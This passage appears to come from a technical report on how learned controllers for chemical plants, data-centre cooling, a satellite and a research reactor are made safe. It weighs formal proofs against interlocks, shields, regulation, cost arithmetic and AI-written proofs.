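Lv and colleagues tested the method on four small control problems, adding five obstacles to each, one at a time. The method restored the proof in every case. After all five obstacles, the average reward was 16.2% lower than that of the original policy. The table shows the time for the first two obstacles.

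| Control problem | Local repair, first obstacle | Full retraining, first obstacle | Local repair, second obstacle |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| B1 | 68 s | 1,516 s | 14 s |
| B2 | 50 s | 1,310 s | 54 s |
| Mountain Car | 322 s | 1,114 s | 29 s |
| Pendulum | 932 s | Failed | 83 s |

Local repair worked where full retraining failed to finish within two hours, which happened for the pendulum's first obstacle and for the second obstacle in all four problems. This is a stronger finding than the 17.3-fold average speedup that Lv and colleagues report for cases where retraining succeeded. The results they present in detail include only three such cases, with speedups of about 22, 26 and 3.5, so the average is a rough guide at best.

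A repair can also take less time than a shield that has to steer around the same obstacle on every run. Over 200 runs of B1 with three new obstacles, the repairs took 96 seconds in total, while the shield's checks and interventions took 573 seconds.

The method needs another system to detect the obstacle. The machine also has to stay safe during the repair, which took more than 15 minutes for the pendulum's first obstacle. The method does not cover changes in the plant itself. A worn valve, for example, affects every state, so engineers cannot confine the problem to one region of states.

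### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that developers of safety-critical AI should have to provide a quantitative safety guarantee. Their proposal combines a model of the world, a formal safety requirement and a verifier that checks the system against both. They consider testing insufficient because conditions in use may differ from those in the tests, especially over long periods. They compare AI with bridges, noting that about a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade and that better theory later cut the failure rate to below 0.4% per decade. The bridge record is good evidence for engineering models, but not specifically for formal proofs.

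Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) argues that people can prove things about symbols but not about the physical world. For example, engineers verified that the Perseverance Mars lander's software was free of certain internal faults, but they did not prove that it would land. According to an analysis that Dickson cites, software accounts for only about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions, so even perfect software would leave about 80% of the risk.

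Dickson also argues that the most worrying threats are too complex to model, that nobody can measure the starting conditions in enough detail, and that AI will not help with the modelling until it is too late. Dickson adds that even a correct proof does not show that a particular machine is the one the proof describes.

The disagreement is partly about what "guarantee" means. Dickson takes the proposal to promise a failure rate of zero. Agustin Martinez Suñe replies that the safety requirement can itself allow some probability of harm. Ammann adds that a model can be reliable without being exact, and that every approach to safety makes assumptions about the world. In this approach, people can at least read the assumptions and challenge them. Writing assumptions down does not make them true, but engineers can monitor only the ones they have written down.

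Dickson's objection about complexity is strongest for threats such as engineered viruses. Zac Hatfield-Dodds likewise argues in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that proofs about the effects of DNA would need far more knowledge of biology than anyone has. Ammann accepts that the approach works best in well-understood, non-chaotic domains, such as controlling electrical grids.

Most of the objections are much weaker for a single plant of that kind. Engineers already have equations for tanks, motors and vehicles, so they don't have to wait for AI to write them. An invariant set covers every state inside it, so engineers need to show only that the plant starts somewhere in the set, not exactly where. This may still be difficult if no sensor measures an important quantity, such as the thickness of deposits inside a column.

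Dickson also expects guarantees to cover only short periods. Ammann replies that short guarantees can still be useful. Operators could run a system for a limited time, then stop it or switch it to a safe mode unless engineers have verified it again. But for a plant that cannot stop quickly, the safe mode itself needs a proof with no time limit.

The objection that the proof may not match the machine is still strong, and it gets stronger as the plant ages. Ammann suggests using cryptography to confirm that a certificate belongs to a particular system. This can show that nobody has changed the controller's software, but not that a valve still opens as far as it did when it was new. Dickson concludes that proofs about physical systems need intensive, continuous inspection. I think this is reasonable for a chemical plant, where maintenance staff could measure the quantities the proof depends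 on, such as the tank's gain, and engineers could check the certificate against the new values.

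## How learned controllers are approved today

Operators have put learned policies in charge of a distillation column, a satellite and the cooling of large buildings without publishing a proof that any of them is safe. They tested each policy in stages and kept an older layer of protection that could overrule it or switch it off. Under the rules for aircraft, industrial plants and reactors, a learned component is likewise easiest to approve when the safety claim rests on something else.

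### The ENEOS distillation column

ENEOS Materials makes synthetic rubber in Yokkaichi, Japan. A distillation column separates butadiene, one of the raw materials, from other hydrocarbons with similar boiling points. The liquid in the column has to stay at a steady level, and the plant saves steam if it heats the column with as much waste heat as possible. Rain or snow can disrupt this by suddenly changing the air temperature.

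The fullest account is Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, which draws on a 2026 conference talk by Yoshiro Sakura, a manager at ENEOS Materials. Yokogawa, which supplied the learned controller, sponsored the article. Before the project, operators adjusted two valves by hand about every 15 minutes because conventional automatic controllers had not worked well on them. Sakura said the company deliberately chose a task that conventional controllers could not handle and kept the controllers that already worked well. The learned controller therefore only had to improve on manual control.

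Yokogawa (2022) and Control Global describe how the policy reached the plant:

1. Engineers built a simulator of the plant and trained the policy in it.
2. They compared the policy's choices with past operating records, including periods when something had gone wrong, and then with live data. They also asked veteran operators whether its instructions made sense. If the policy's behaviour was hard to explain, or its energy benefit was unclear, they went back to training.
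3. For six months, operators reviewed the policy's recommendations and entered the ones they accepted by hand.
4. The policy then set the valves directly, within rule-based limits.

The plant's alarms, emergency shutdown equipment and interlocks (mechanisms that block an action unless certain conditions hold) stayed active throughout. Operators could stop the policy at any time, and the companies had planned what to do if it malfunctioned.

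The first long test ran for 35 days (840 hours), from 17 January to 21 February 2022. The policy made about 3,400 adjustments, one every 15 minutes. No operator took over, and the column made no off-specification product. But in Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, a member of the plant's staff recalls several phone calls from operators asking whether they could stop the AI, which was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of. The test therefore ran without interruption partly because people decided to leave the policy on.

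ENEOS Materials formally adopted the controller in March 2023, after about a year in which outdoor temperatures varied by some 40°C. By 2026 it had been in routine service for more than four years, and Sakura reported no problems caused by the model. Steam use fell by about 40% compared with manual control. According to a footnote in the adoption announcement, Yokogawa (2023), the baseline is the steam previously used to maintain the liquid level, so the figure does not cover the whole plant.

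These results come from the companies that built and bought the system. PROCESS Worldwide's *Next-Gen Control Technology AI Autonomously Runs Chemical Plant for 35 Days* cites a press release as its source, and the Journal of Petroleum Technology, a professional society's magazine, also relays the companies' statements. Neither adds an independent measurement. Still, a company that sells the plant's product would probably notice if the column often went wrong, and the decision to keep the policy running for years is evidence that it works.

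It is less clear which policy produced the record. According to the 2023 announcement, the same model stayed in use after the plant was modified during a maintenance shutdown. In the interview, staff describe a new, more stable version that started in April 2022, after the 35-day test. Both statements could be true if they refer to different shutdowns. But if the version changed in April 2022, one policy ran in the 35-day test and another in the four years of service. The staff also say they are building another version. Under Littlewood's rule for software fixes, the count of failure-free hours would restart with each version.

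None of the companies' accounts mentions formal verification. The staff's confidence rests largely on the plant's safety equipment and on being able to "simply stop the AI and go back to normal DCS operation". (The DCS, or distributed control system, is the plant's conventional control computer.) But for these two valves, normal operation meant an experienced person adjusting them by hand, and ENEOS Materials lists the retirement of such people among the pressures on its industry. The longer the policy runs, the weaker this fallback could become, because operators who have not set the valves for years may do it less well. Regular practice would help, as it does for airline pilots.

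### Cooling systems that keep learning

Google has gone further in one respect by letting a controller learn from the system it controls. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes a program that reads thousands of sensors every five minutes. Neural networks predict how different actions would affect energy use, and the program picks the action with the lowest predicted use among those that satisfy a set of safety limits. An earlier version only made recommendations, but the operators found that carrying them out took too much effort. By Google's own figures, the improvement over past performance grew from 12% to about 30% in the first nine months of direct control.

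Gamble and Gao list eight safety mechanisms. The program rejects actions when it has little confidence in its predictions, and checks the rest against limits set by the operators. The data centre's local control system then checks each command against its own limits. If the program still breaks a limit, the system switches automatically to a neutral state. Operators can also return to the ordinary rule-based controls at any time. Google calls the double check "two-layer verification", but it tests one action at a time and does not prove what will happen afterwards. The engineers also confined the program to a narrow operating range, and accepted smaller savings as a result.

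Reviewers disagree about whether this was reinforcement learning. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (2024) counts it. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) would count it only if a public primary source showed that the controller was more than a predictive one. The closest to such a source is *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022), a paper from DeepMind, Google and the building-services company Trane. It describes the main reinforcement learning algorithm used in two commercial buildings as similar to the one in Google's data centres.

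In the paper on the two buildings, the policy received 50 measurements every five minutes and chose 12 settings for the machines that chill the buildings' water. It generated 100,000 candidate actions and discarded any that broke one of 59 limits on the actions themselves. It then discarded those it predicted would break one of 24 limits on later measurements, such as temperatures and flow rates. It usually chose the remaining action with the lowest predicted energy use, but occasionally tried another to learn.

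The first 59 limits hold by construction because a program can always block a forbidden action. The other 24 depend on what the building does next, and Luo and colleagues found them impossible to guarantee. They instead designed the policy to stay within these limits if its predictions were right. In service it did so most of the time, about as often as Trane's rule-based controller. That was acceptable because a small violation did little harm. The building's management system could also change any action before it reached the equipment.

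The trials lasted three months at each site, with the policy and the rule-based controller running on alternate days. The policy used 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other.

A learned controller can pass an ordinary test without being fit for use, as happened in this project. The historical data came from a rule-based controller that often chose the same settings, so the networks learned to predict energy use from the measurements alone and ignored the actions. Their predictions were accurate on that data but useless for choosing between actions. The engineers found the fault by changing one setting at a time, such as raising the water temperature half a degree Fahrenheit, and checking whether the predicted energy use changed as an expert would expect.

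They also had trouble writing down what the policy must not do. Building managers could recognise a violation when they saw one, but had never needed to list every limit in advance. Some combinations of limits left no permitted action, and others were so tight that the rule-based controller broke them too. Anyone trying to prove such a policy safe would first need the same list, and would have the same difficulty writing it.

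The engineers also retrained the policy every day on all the data collected so far, so any proof about it would have applied for only one day.

### A satellite and a research reactor

The small German satellite InnoCube cannot be repaired in orbit, so its team limited what the satellite's learned policy could do and for how long. In *LeLaR*, Djebko, Baumann and colleagues (2025) trained a policy to turn InnoCube by changing the speed of three spinning wheels inside it. The final version trained for a billion one-second steps, or about 32 years of simulated flight, in 100-second episodes.

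An earlier version of the policy was first tested in orbit on 30 October 2025, and it turned the satellite to within 1 degree of its target on every axis in 114 seconds. In later tests with the final version, the wheels sometimes did not respond to commands for up to about 20 seconds after starting. The policy still reached its targets, but the simulator did not include this fault, so a proof based on that simulator would not have covered those tests.

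A "Safety Cage", a design recommended in a machine-learning handbook from Europe's space standards body, protected the satellite. The team first analysed how a bad controller could harm the satellite. Spinning faster than 20 degrees a second, for instance, could strain its antennas and make its solar panels less effective. A separate monitor tracked the spin rate, wheel speeds and other measurements, and switched the controller off if any of them passed its limit. The satellite would then drift without active control, which is safe for InnoCube because its solar panels collect enough power even while it tumbles. Djebko and colleagues report a failure analysis, simulations and flight tests, but no formal proof.

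Each unattended experiment lasted at most 15 minutes, too short to test the main long-term problem: small outside forces gradually add momentum that the wheels cannot remove by themselves. The team had originally trained a second network to remove it with electromagnets, but testing that takes more than 2,000 seconds, so they flew only the part that controls the wheels. The flights are good evidence that a policy can move from a simulator to orbit, but not that it could run a satellite for years.

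*Reinforcement Learning for Spacecraft and Space-Mission Autonomy* (2026), a review, contrasts InnoCube with an earlier European satellite, OPS-SAT. On OPS-SAT, researchers tested the software and sent commands to the wheels but never let a learned policy respond to the satellite's motion. The review recommends that every flight report state how much authority the policy had and who or what supervised it.

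In July 2026, researchers used a learned policy on a working nuclear reactor, PUR-1, a low-power research reactor at Purdue University in Indiana. *The PUR-1 Cyber-Physical Digital Twin* (Theos, Lau and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first American reactor licensed to run with fully digital controls. In the test, computers in Idaho adjusted the reactor's power over a cloud connection through Virginia by moving an auxiliary control rod. According to Idaho National Laboratory's *Researchers achieve remote, autonomous power control of a research reactor* (2026), the team began with an ordinary automatic control loop and then added a reinforcement learning model. Nuclear News' *Researchers demonstrate remote real-time adjustment of PUR-1 reactor* (2026) describes the learned model as the simulator, but according to the laboratory, it ran inside the simulation software.

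The policy was meant to smooth out small changes in power, and the reactor's own safety system could still override it. The laboratory's announcement gives no running time or error figures and mentions no proof. A proof of this closed loop would also have to allow for delays and lost connections between three states.

### Why these operators managed without a proof

| Deployment | What the policy controls | Time in control | What protects the system if the policy fails |
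|---|---|---|---|
| ENEOS column | Two valves | More than four years | Interlocks, emergency shutdown and operators |
| Google data centres | Cooling equipment | Some months by August 2018 | Local limits and rule-based controls |
| Two commercial buildings | 12 chiller settings | Alternate days for three months | Building management system |
| InnoCube | Three wheels | Up to 15 minutes at a time | Monitor and idle state |
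| PUR-1 | Auxiliary control rod | Not reported | Reactor safety system |

In each case, the protection either existed before the policy or was much simpler than the policy, so engineers could assess the protection with familiar methods and change the policy without repeating the whole safety argument.

Another reason is that some of these operators had no model on which to base a proof. Luo and colleagues had no accurate simulator of either building. They chose reinforcement learning partly because it does not need a detailed physical model, which is expensive to build and maintain for every site. A verifier, however, would need the equations from such a model. ENEOS and InnoCube did have simulators, but a simulator good enough for training may be too complicated for a verification tool, or may leave out faults such as the unresponsive wheels.

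InnoCube's policy has 192 hidden units, well below the thousand or so in the largest controllers that Sasaki and colleagues' tools have to handle, so network size was probably not the main obstacle to verifying it. But a 15-minute experiment takes 900 decisions, which is a lot for a step-by-step proof to cover.

Many companies don't let a learned program control equipment directly. In a common design described by Electronic Design, a conventional controller keeps operating the equipment while a learned program adjusts its settings. This lets the company keep its existing safety certifications, but some adjustments can still be unsafe. In the tank example, a program that lowered the gain below one sixth would leave the conventional controller with no invariant interval. The permitted range of settings therefore needs its own justification, which is much easier to provide for a simple controller.

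### Aviation

Aviation has the most developed plans for approving a learned component on its own merits. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) describes the initial guidance that the European and American regulators, EASA and the FAA, have published for future certification. Conventional aircraft software follows a V-shaped process, in which engineers work down from requirements to code and back up through matching tests. EASA's W-shaped version adds stages for training a model and checking what it has learned.

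A joint group from the standards bodies EUROCAE and SAE has been turning this approach into a detailed standard, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in America. According to *Open-source Stand-Alone Versatile Tensor Accelerator* (2025), the standard was still in development in September 2025, and regulators were expected to accept it as a way of showing compliance. The first half of the W covers designing the model, and the second covers implementing and verifying it on the aircraft's hardware, where rounding can undermine a proof. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) cites a study that applied the draft to ACAS Xu.

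Regulators have been more cautious about reinforcement learning. The second issue of EASA's concept paper, from March 2024, covered networks that learn from examples and stay fixed after approval. It left reinforcement learning and learning in service for later. The FAA's 2024 roadmap likewise separates systems that have finished learning from those that keep learning. Extending the guidance to fixed policies trained by reinforcement learning would be easier than extending it to learning in service, because after training such a policy is a network like any other.

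In aviation, formal proof is welcome as evidence for approval but is not sufficient on its own. In 2023, EASA and the manufacturer Collins Aerospace studied its use for neural networks. Researchers had earlier used the Reluplex tool to prove ten properties of ACAS Xu networks. Those properties concern single decisions, so they do not rule out the near-collisions that Bak and Tran found in the closed loop.

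*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* instead requires the network to agree with the policy it replaces at every point on a complete grid of inputs. Engineers could then reuse the case for trusting the older system. This helps less with most policies trained by reinforcement learning, because there is usually no trusted lookup table to compare them with.

*Bounding the Black Box* (2026) argues that formal verification becomes impractical beyond a few thousand neurons. This objection is serious for networks that interpret camera images but weaker for the small control policies described here.

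### Industrial plants and reactors

Industrial safety standards give operators a strong reason to keep a learned policy out of the safety system. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 advises against using artificial intelligence for fault correction above the lowest of its four safety levels. It recommends formal proof for the higher levels, so assessors would be familiar with proofs as evidence, but it gives no method for applying one to a trained network.

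ISO and IEC addressed that gap in a 2024 technical report on functional safety and AI, TR 5469. It sorts AI components by whether existing safety methods are enough to assess them, and discusses supervising a learned component with a conventional one. A technical report offers guidance but sets no requirements, so a company cannot claim certification against it.

Cybersecurity agencies give similar advice. In December 2025, America's CISA and agencies in several allied countries published principles for using AI in operational technology, the computers that run physical equipment. The agencies recommend human oversight and fail-safe arrangements, so that a plant can keep operating safely when the AI is wrong or under attack. A proof of the learned policy would not replace these safeguards in the surrounding system, because an attacker who can alter a sensor reading can break the proof's assumptions.

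Japan's economy ministry subsidised the ENEOS test and has its own guidelines on the reliability of AI in plant safety. According to Yokogawa, one manager from each company had served on the committee that wrote them. The applicants were therefore unusually expert, and other plants may find the same process harder to follow.

Idaho National Laboratory says its nuclear reactor test at Purdue fits the American regulator's requirements because the learned controller works "alongside, not in place of" the safety system. That claim covers one experiment and is not a general approval of learned control. In 2024 the American, British and Canadian nuclear regulators published joint considerations for AI developers, which offer advice but no licensing route.

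### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act is the broadest of these rules, but its main duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as machinery. The listed uses include safety components in road traffic and in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity.

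As adopted in 2024, the Act allows learned components and does not ban learning in service. If the provider describes the planned changes in the original assessment, the system does not need a new assessment each time it learns. That could suit a cooling controller that retrains daily within fixed limits, though someone would still have to show that the limits are enough. The Act requires risk management, testing, human oversight and robustness, and it names backup and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve robustness. It does not require a formal proof, but a provider could offer one as part of the evidence.

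Whether a learned controller counts as high-risk under the EU AI Act can depend on the safeguards around it. The Act defines a safety component as one that performs a safety function, or whose failure would endanger people or property. If independent interlocks make a bad command harmless, an operator has a good argument that the controller is not a safety component. The argument fails if the interlocks cannot act in time, or if shutting the plant down is itself dangerous.

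## Which guarantees would change a decision to deploy

A safety proof is most likely to change a decision when a failure would cost far more than the policy earns and nothing else would prevent that failure. The ENEOS column had interlocks and an emergency shutdown, so the company could switch on its policy without a proof. It might want a proof before removing the interlocks or installing the policy at 50 other plants. Each of these decisions needs different evidence.

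### Six decisions

The table matches each decision with the weakest guarantee that would justify it when failures are serious. The matches are based on the arguments in earlier sections, not on any published standard. If failures are mild and frequent enough to measure, a statistical record can justify any of the six decisions.

| Decision | Weakest sufficient guarantee | What to monitor |
|---|---|---|
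| Let the policy act without human review | Finite-horizon proof covering the time a person needs to take over | Sensor errors, operators' response time |
| Widen its operating limits | Robust invariant set that includes the new range | Size of disturbances, response of the equipment |
| Remove or simplify a backup layer | Robust invariant set for the policy alone, plus a low measured rate of broken assumptions | Every fault the backup used to catch |
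| Use it where no safe shutdown exists | Probability bound for all time, if small enough | Pattern of disturbances, wear |
| Copy it to many sites | Robust invariant set that holds for every site's equipment and climate | Each site's measured values |
| Update it without repeating the safety trials | Verified shield that does not depend on the policy's weights | How often the shield intervenes |

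Human review mainly protects against failures in the next few minutes. Suppose a driver needs ten seconds to take over from a cruise controller. A proof that covers the next 100 steps and is renewed as the car drives gives the same short-term protection, provided the driver can still recover from every state in which those steps might end. For a policy that adjusts a valve every 15 minutes, a proof covering one or two steps may be enough.

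A good record within the old limits is weak evidence of safety within wider ones. In the tank example, engineers who have run the policy only between −1 and 1 can check larger intervals by calculation. From 2, the worst next value is 1.9, so [−2, 2] is invariant with the same margin of 0.1 as [−1, 1]. At 3 the margin is zero, and beyond 3 there is no guarantee.

Removing a backup is the hardest step to justify. A proof rules out failures only while its assumptions hold, but a backup also protects the plant when they don't. If the backup prevents harm in 99 of every 100 cases where an assumption fails, removing it makes harm 100 times as likely in those cases.

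If a system has no safe shutdown and its task has no fixed end, the operator cannot rely on stopping it before the period covered by a finite-horizon proof ends. A probability bound for all time is weaker than a robust invariant set around the starting state, but it still requires a robust invariant set somewhere in the plant's safe region. Under the conditions of Wu, Ong and Xue's theorem, a plant with no such set is certain to fail eventually.

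Deploying many copies of a policy multiplies the risk, as in a fleet of aircraft or cars. An assumption that holds at every other site may also fail at one that is unusually hot.

Updating the policy doesn't invalidate a shield's proof, but the new policy may work badly or trigger the shield constantly. Operators would still need to test its performance, though the shield would make it less dangerous to do so on the plant itself.

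### A cost example

Suppose a policy earns V more per year than the current way of running the plant, and each failure costs L. If the policy causes λ extra failures per year, it is worth deploying when λL is less than V.

Four years without a failure support a rate of at most 0.75 a year, so the record alone justifies deployment only if L is below about 1.3V. If the policy saves $1 million a year, a failure must cost less than about $1.3 million. This limit is cautious because 0.75 is the highest rate that the record does not rule out. An operator who initially considered all rates equally likely would now expect 0.25 failures a year, which raises the limit to $4 million.

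Neither figure is enough if a failure costs $20 million. The policy then has to fail less than once in 20 years, or 0.05 times a year, and showing that by the rule of three takes 60 failure-free years. If the human operators now running the plant cause such a failure once in 50 years, the break-even rate for the policy rises to 0.07 failures a year.

A proof for unlimited time removes the failures that would happen while all its assumptions hold. The remaining rate is a × m, where a is the number of times a year that an assumption breaks, and m is the chance that a break leads to a failure because the monitor and fallback do not prevent it. If the proof and the monitoring cost C a year, the policy is worth deploying when

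amL < V − C.

Both a and m need evidence. If the monitors recorded no broken assumption in the four years, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.75 for a, which is too high to show any benefit from the proof. To estimate m, engineers can break assumptions on purpose, in a simulator or at a safe moment on the plant. For example, they can make a thermometer read too high or restrict a valve, then check whether the fallback takes over in time. If it does so in all of 59 tests, m is at most about 5%, with 95% confidence.

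The failure rate is then at most 0.75 × 5%, or 0.0375 a year, with at least 90% confidence that both limits hold. If C is $100,000, the policy is worth deploying as long as a failure costs less than $24 million, 18 times the limit from the record alone. Without the proof, the policy might also fail while every valve and sensor was working properly, and the record would be consistent with up to 0.75 such failures a year.

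The estimate depends on how well the tests represent real faults, which may be harder to detect than the ones engineers create. An assumption that nobody wrote down has no monitor, so its failures are missing from a. Maintenance records can help with the known assumptions, because thousands of plants use similar valves and thermometers even though very few use learned policies.

A probability bound that covers all time limits the total expected loss, however long the policy runs. If the policy has at most a 1% chance of ever failing, that loss is at most 0.01L, as long as the assumptions hold. For a $20 million failure, that is at most $200,000, or less than three months of savings.

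The sum treats L as the operator's own money. But if a failure could kill people nearby, a regulator may limit the failure rate no matter how much the policy earns.

### When a proof changes nothing

By the same arithmetic, many operators can reasonably do without a proof. Suppose the interlocks prevent harm from 99% of the policy's dangerous mistakes. If the policy makes 0.75 such mistakes a year, harm occurs only 0.0075 times a year. With savings of $1 million a year, the policy is worth deploying if a harmful mistake costs less than about $133 million. This calculation requires testing the interlocks, but it doesn't require a proof about the network.

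ENEOS seems to have reasoned this way. Control Global reports that Sakura told the conference "the AI model was never the only safety barrier". A safety proof for the policy might have reassured the operators who wanted to stop it during the first test, but probably would not have changed the decision to run it.

A guarantee also wouldn't change the decision when failures are minor and easy to correct. If a cooling policy lets a building get slightly too warm, the operator can correct it the same afternoon, and a few months of trials will show how often it happens. The money for a proof might then be better spent on a second thermometer, which protects against wrong temperature readings, because the proof assumes the readings are correct.

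The objection is weaker when triggering the existing protection is expensive. A shutdown that prevents an explosion may still halt production for days. If the policy triggers a shutdown every month, the interlocks have kept people safe, but the policy may be losing money. A proof that the policy stays within the interlocks' limits would be valuable even though it prevents no accidents.

### Precedents in aircraft and trains

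Regulators and engineers have accepted proofs in place of tests before, though for software that people wrote. DO-333, a 2011 supplement to the avionics software standard DO-178C, lets developers use formal analysis instead of some reviews and tests. They must justify that the method is sound and still run some tests on the real flight computer. Airbus had already used proofs for part of the A380's software instead of unit tests, which check small pieces of a program separately.

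To formally verify code, engineers first write detailed requirements and then prove that the code meets them. Nobody writes requirements that determine the weights of a learned policy. A proof could therefore replace tests only for properties that someone has stated separately, such as staying inside an invariant set.

The driverless Line 14 of the Paris metro opened in 1998 with safety software that Matra Transport had developed using the B method. Programmers using this method start from a mathematical specification, refine it into code in small steps, and prove each step correct. *Météor* (Behm, Benoit and colleagues, 1999) describes the project, which required about 28,000 proofs for 86,000 lines of code. The company dropped unit tests for this software, and later testing found no errors in it.

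The metro proofs covered the software's logic, while engineers dealt with braking distances and other physical questions separately. A metro train can also usually stop if something might be wrong. A learned policy for a chemical plant has neither advantage, because its safety depends on the plant's physics and a sudden stop may be dangerous.

ACAS X, a family of collision-avoidance systems for aircraft, is a closer comparison. The version for airliners tells pilots to climb or descend. Its developers computed the advice by optimisation, which produced a huge table of numbers. In *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for the Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015) worked out the positions and speeds from which each kind of advice prevents a near-collision, and proved the result by computer. They then compared the table with their theorem and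 found cases where the two conflicted.

The proof revealed problems during development, but approval still depended on large simulations and flight tests. The proof was also easier than one for a continuously running policy, because an encounter between two aircraft is short and the theorem assumes that the pilot follows the advice and the other aircraft holds a steady course.

### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

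Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has made the largest recent attempt to show that guarantees can open up new uses of AI. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) proposed that AI should help experts write mathematical models of physical systems, train controllers for them and search for safety proofs. A small, trusted program would check the proofs, and people would audit the mathematical models and requirements.

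Dalrymple expected sceptics to say that nobody would use verified systems even if they worked. The plan was to answer them by having at least one organisation run such a system in production. Possible demonstrations included balancing electricity grids, managing supply chains, optimising clinical trials and directing 5G signals. Balancing Britain's grid cost £7 billion in 2022/3, according to ARIA (2024), so cutting that by 1% would have saved £70 million. By April 2025, nine teams were working on the applications part of the £59 million programme, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025).

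The programme has since moved away from physical systems. In late 2025 ARIA cancelled the machine-learning part, for which it had reserved £18 million. That part was supposed to produce a learned controller for an important system, at least in simulation, that had a verified limit on its risk and outperformed uncertified alternatives. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that general AI models were likely to gain the necessary skills without a dedicated team.

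ARIA then dropped a planned second round of funding for physical applications, although the first-round projects will run to their scheduled end. Researchers on one of these projects interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and are now building tools with industrial partners. The new money has gone to cybersecurity instead, and the programme's web page, *Safeguarded AI*, lists eight such projects that share £22 million.

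In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised plan from May 2026, Ammann still expects guarantees to allow AI to control systems in fields such as energy, with benefits of hundreds of millions of pounds a year. Her best precedent is HACMS, an earlier American software security programme in which verified components withstood prolonged attacks by expert testers on real machines, including a helicopter with a crew.

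ARIA changed course because AI was advancing quickly, not because a physical demonstration had failed. But ARIA has not yet shown that a proof would lead an operator to let a learned controller run a grid or a plant.

### Proofs written by AI

Proofs used to take too much work for most controllers. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (Donaldson, 2026) gives the example of seL4, an operating-system kernel with 8,700 lines of code and about 165,000 lines of proof. Adding one feature later took about a person-year of further proof work.

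AI has made some of this work much easier. In *LLM-Powered Automatic Theorem Proving and Synthesis for Hybrid Systems and Games*, Kabra, Laurent and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 write proofs for five control problems, including a train with air brakes, a chemical reaction and a nuclear plant's coolant system. A theorem prover, KeYmaera X, checked each attempt and reported where it failed. The program then summarised the lessons from that attempt and tried again.

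The program proved all five problems, although the prover's own automatic methods could not prove any. The AI calls for each problem cost about $6 to $16. The program solved the coolant problem in less than an hour and a half, while a human expert had needed three days. Several of the proofs cover unlimited time and treat quantities such as maximum flow as symbols, so one proof can cover many plants. This could be particularly useful for copying a controller to new sites.

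Kabra and colleagues also used the program to search for sets of safe actions and the starting conditions under which they work. It succeeded on four of the five problems. Engineers could use such a set as a shield around a learned policy.

*LLM2Cert* (Cao, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested AI on a wider range of certificates. A language model proposes a certificate and, where needed, a policy. Automatic solvers check the conditions they can handle, and the rest go to an AI agent that writes proofs in Lean, a language in which a small program called the kernel checks every step. The method verified 81 of 105 systems, compared with 57 using solvers alone and 60 using Lean alone.

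In one example with two state variables, the system starts within 0.6 of the origin, and the unsafe region is a disc more than 1.8 away. The AI proposed a policy and the certificate B = x₁² + x₂² − 1 (using the earlier sign convention), so the protected set is a disc of radius 1. Solvers proved three of the four conditions but timed out on the last, which requires the motion to point inward everywhere on the disc's edge. The Lean agent proved it on the third attempt and showed that B falls there at a rate of at least 0.3. The system would therefore stay in the disc under any added disturbance smaller than 0.15, although the original problem has none.

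Cao and colleagues also rechecked certificates from five older methods. The older methods reported success on 19 of the 51 systems that at least one of them could handle, but only 11 of those results held under the exact conditions. The others relied on a numerical tolerance or failed a stricter check. Before removing a safeguard because of a certificate, an operator should therefore check which conditions the certificate satisfies exactly.

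The policies in these results were short formulas, not trained neural networks. Donaldson doubts that AI will fundamentally change the limits of automatic verification, because a better language model does not reduce the number of states to check. For a learned policy, AI may help most by finding a simple certificate or shield, while specialised solvers check the network itself.

AI could also make updates easier by repairing the proofs they break. Donaldson cites engineers at Amazon Web Services who found that small, seemingly unrelated edits could stop verified code from passing its checks, a problem that became severe enough to delay releases. A policy that changes every day would need its proofs repaired just as often.

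### Whether modelling becomes the bottleneck

In both sets of experiments, people supplied the equations of motion and the definition of safety. The low overhead therefore does not include the modelling and specification work that Luo and colleagues found so difficult in real buildings.

A proof checker does not catch mistakes in the statement being proved. Mejari, Piga and Forgione (2026), in *From Pen-and-Paper to Machine-Checked Proofs*, used an AI assistant to write Lean proofs about control, including one for an invariant interval. They warn that Lean's kernel checks only the proof, not whether the statement is the intended one. For example, Lean defines division by zero as zero. Suppose engineers require a car's stopping distance, v²/(2b), to be shorter than the gap ahead, where v is the car's speed and b is its braking deceleration. If they forget to require that b is above zero, a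 car with no brakes has a calculated stopping distance of zero and meets the requirement.

Stating results formally can also reveal mistakes. Mejari and colleagues found that a lemma in a standard textbook holds with probability one, although its wording implies that it holds in every possible case. Libraries of definitions could prevent some errors of this kind. *Foundations of Machine-Checked Control Theory in Lean* (2026) provides reusable certificates, each with a theorem stating exactly when the certificate guarantees stability or invariance.

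AI can also write requirements, but *FM-Agent* (2026) notes that one earlier system derived its specifications largely from the existing program, so they reflected what the program already did. Applied to a learned policy, this approach could turn dangerous behavior into a requirement. People who know the plant would still have to decide which states are unsafe.

Modelling and specification therefore seem likely to become the main cost for small systems whose equations engineers already know. Verification remains difficult for large networks and for plants with many variables. In the cost example, making proofs and monitoring free would raise the acceptable cost of a failure only from $24 million to about $27 million, while halving the rate at which assumptions break would raise it to $48 million.
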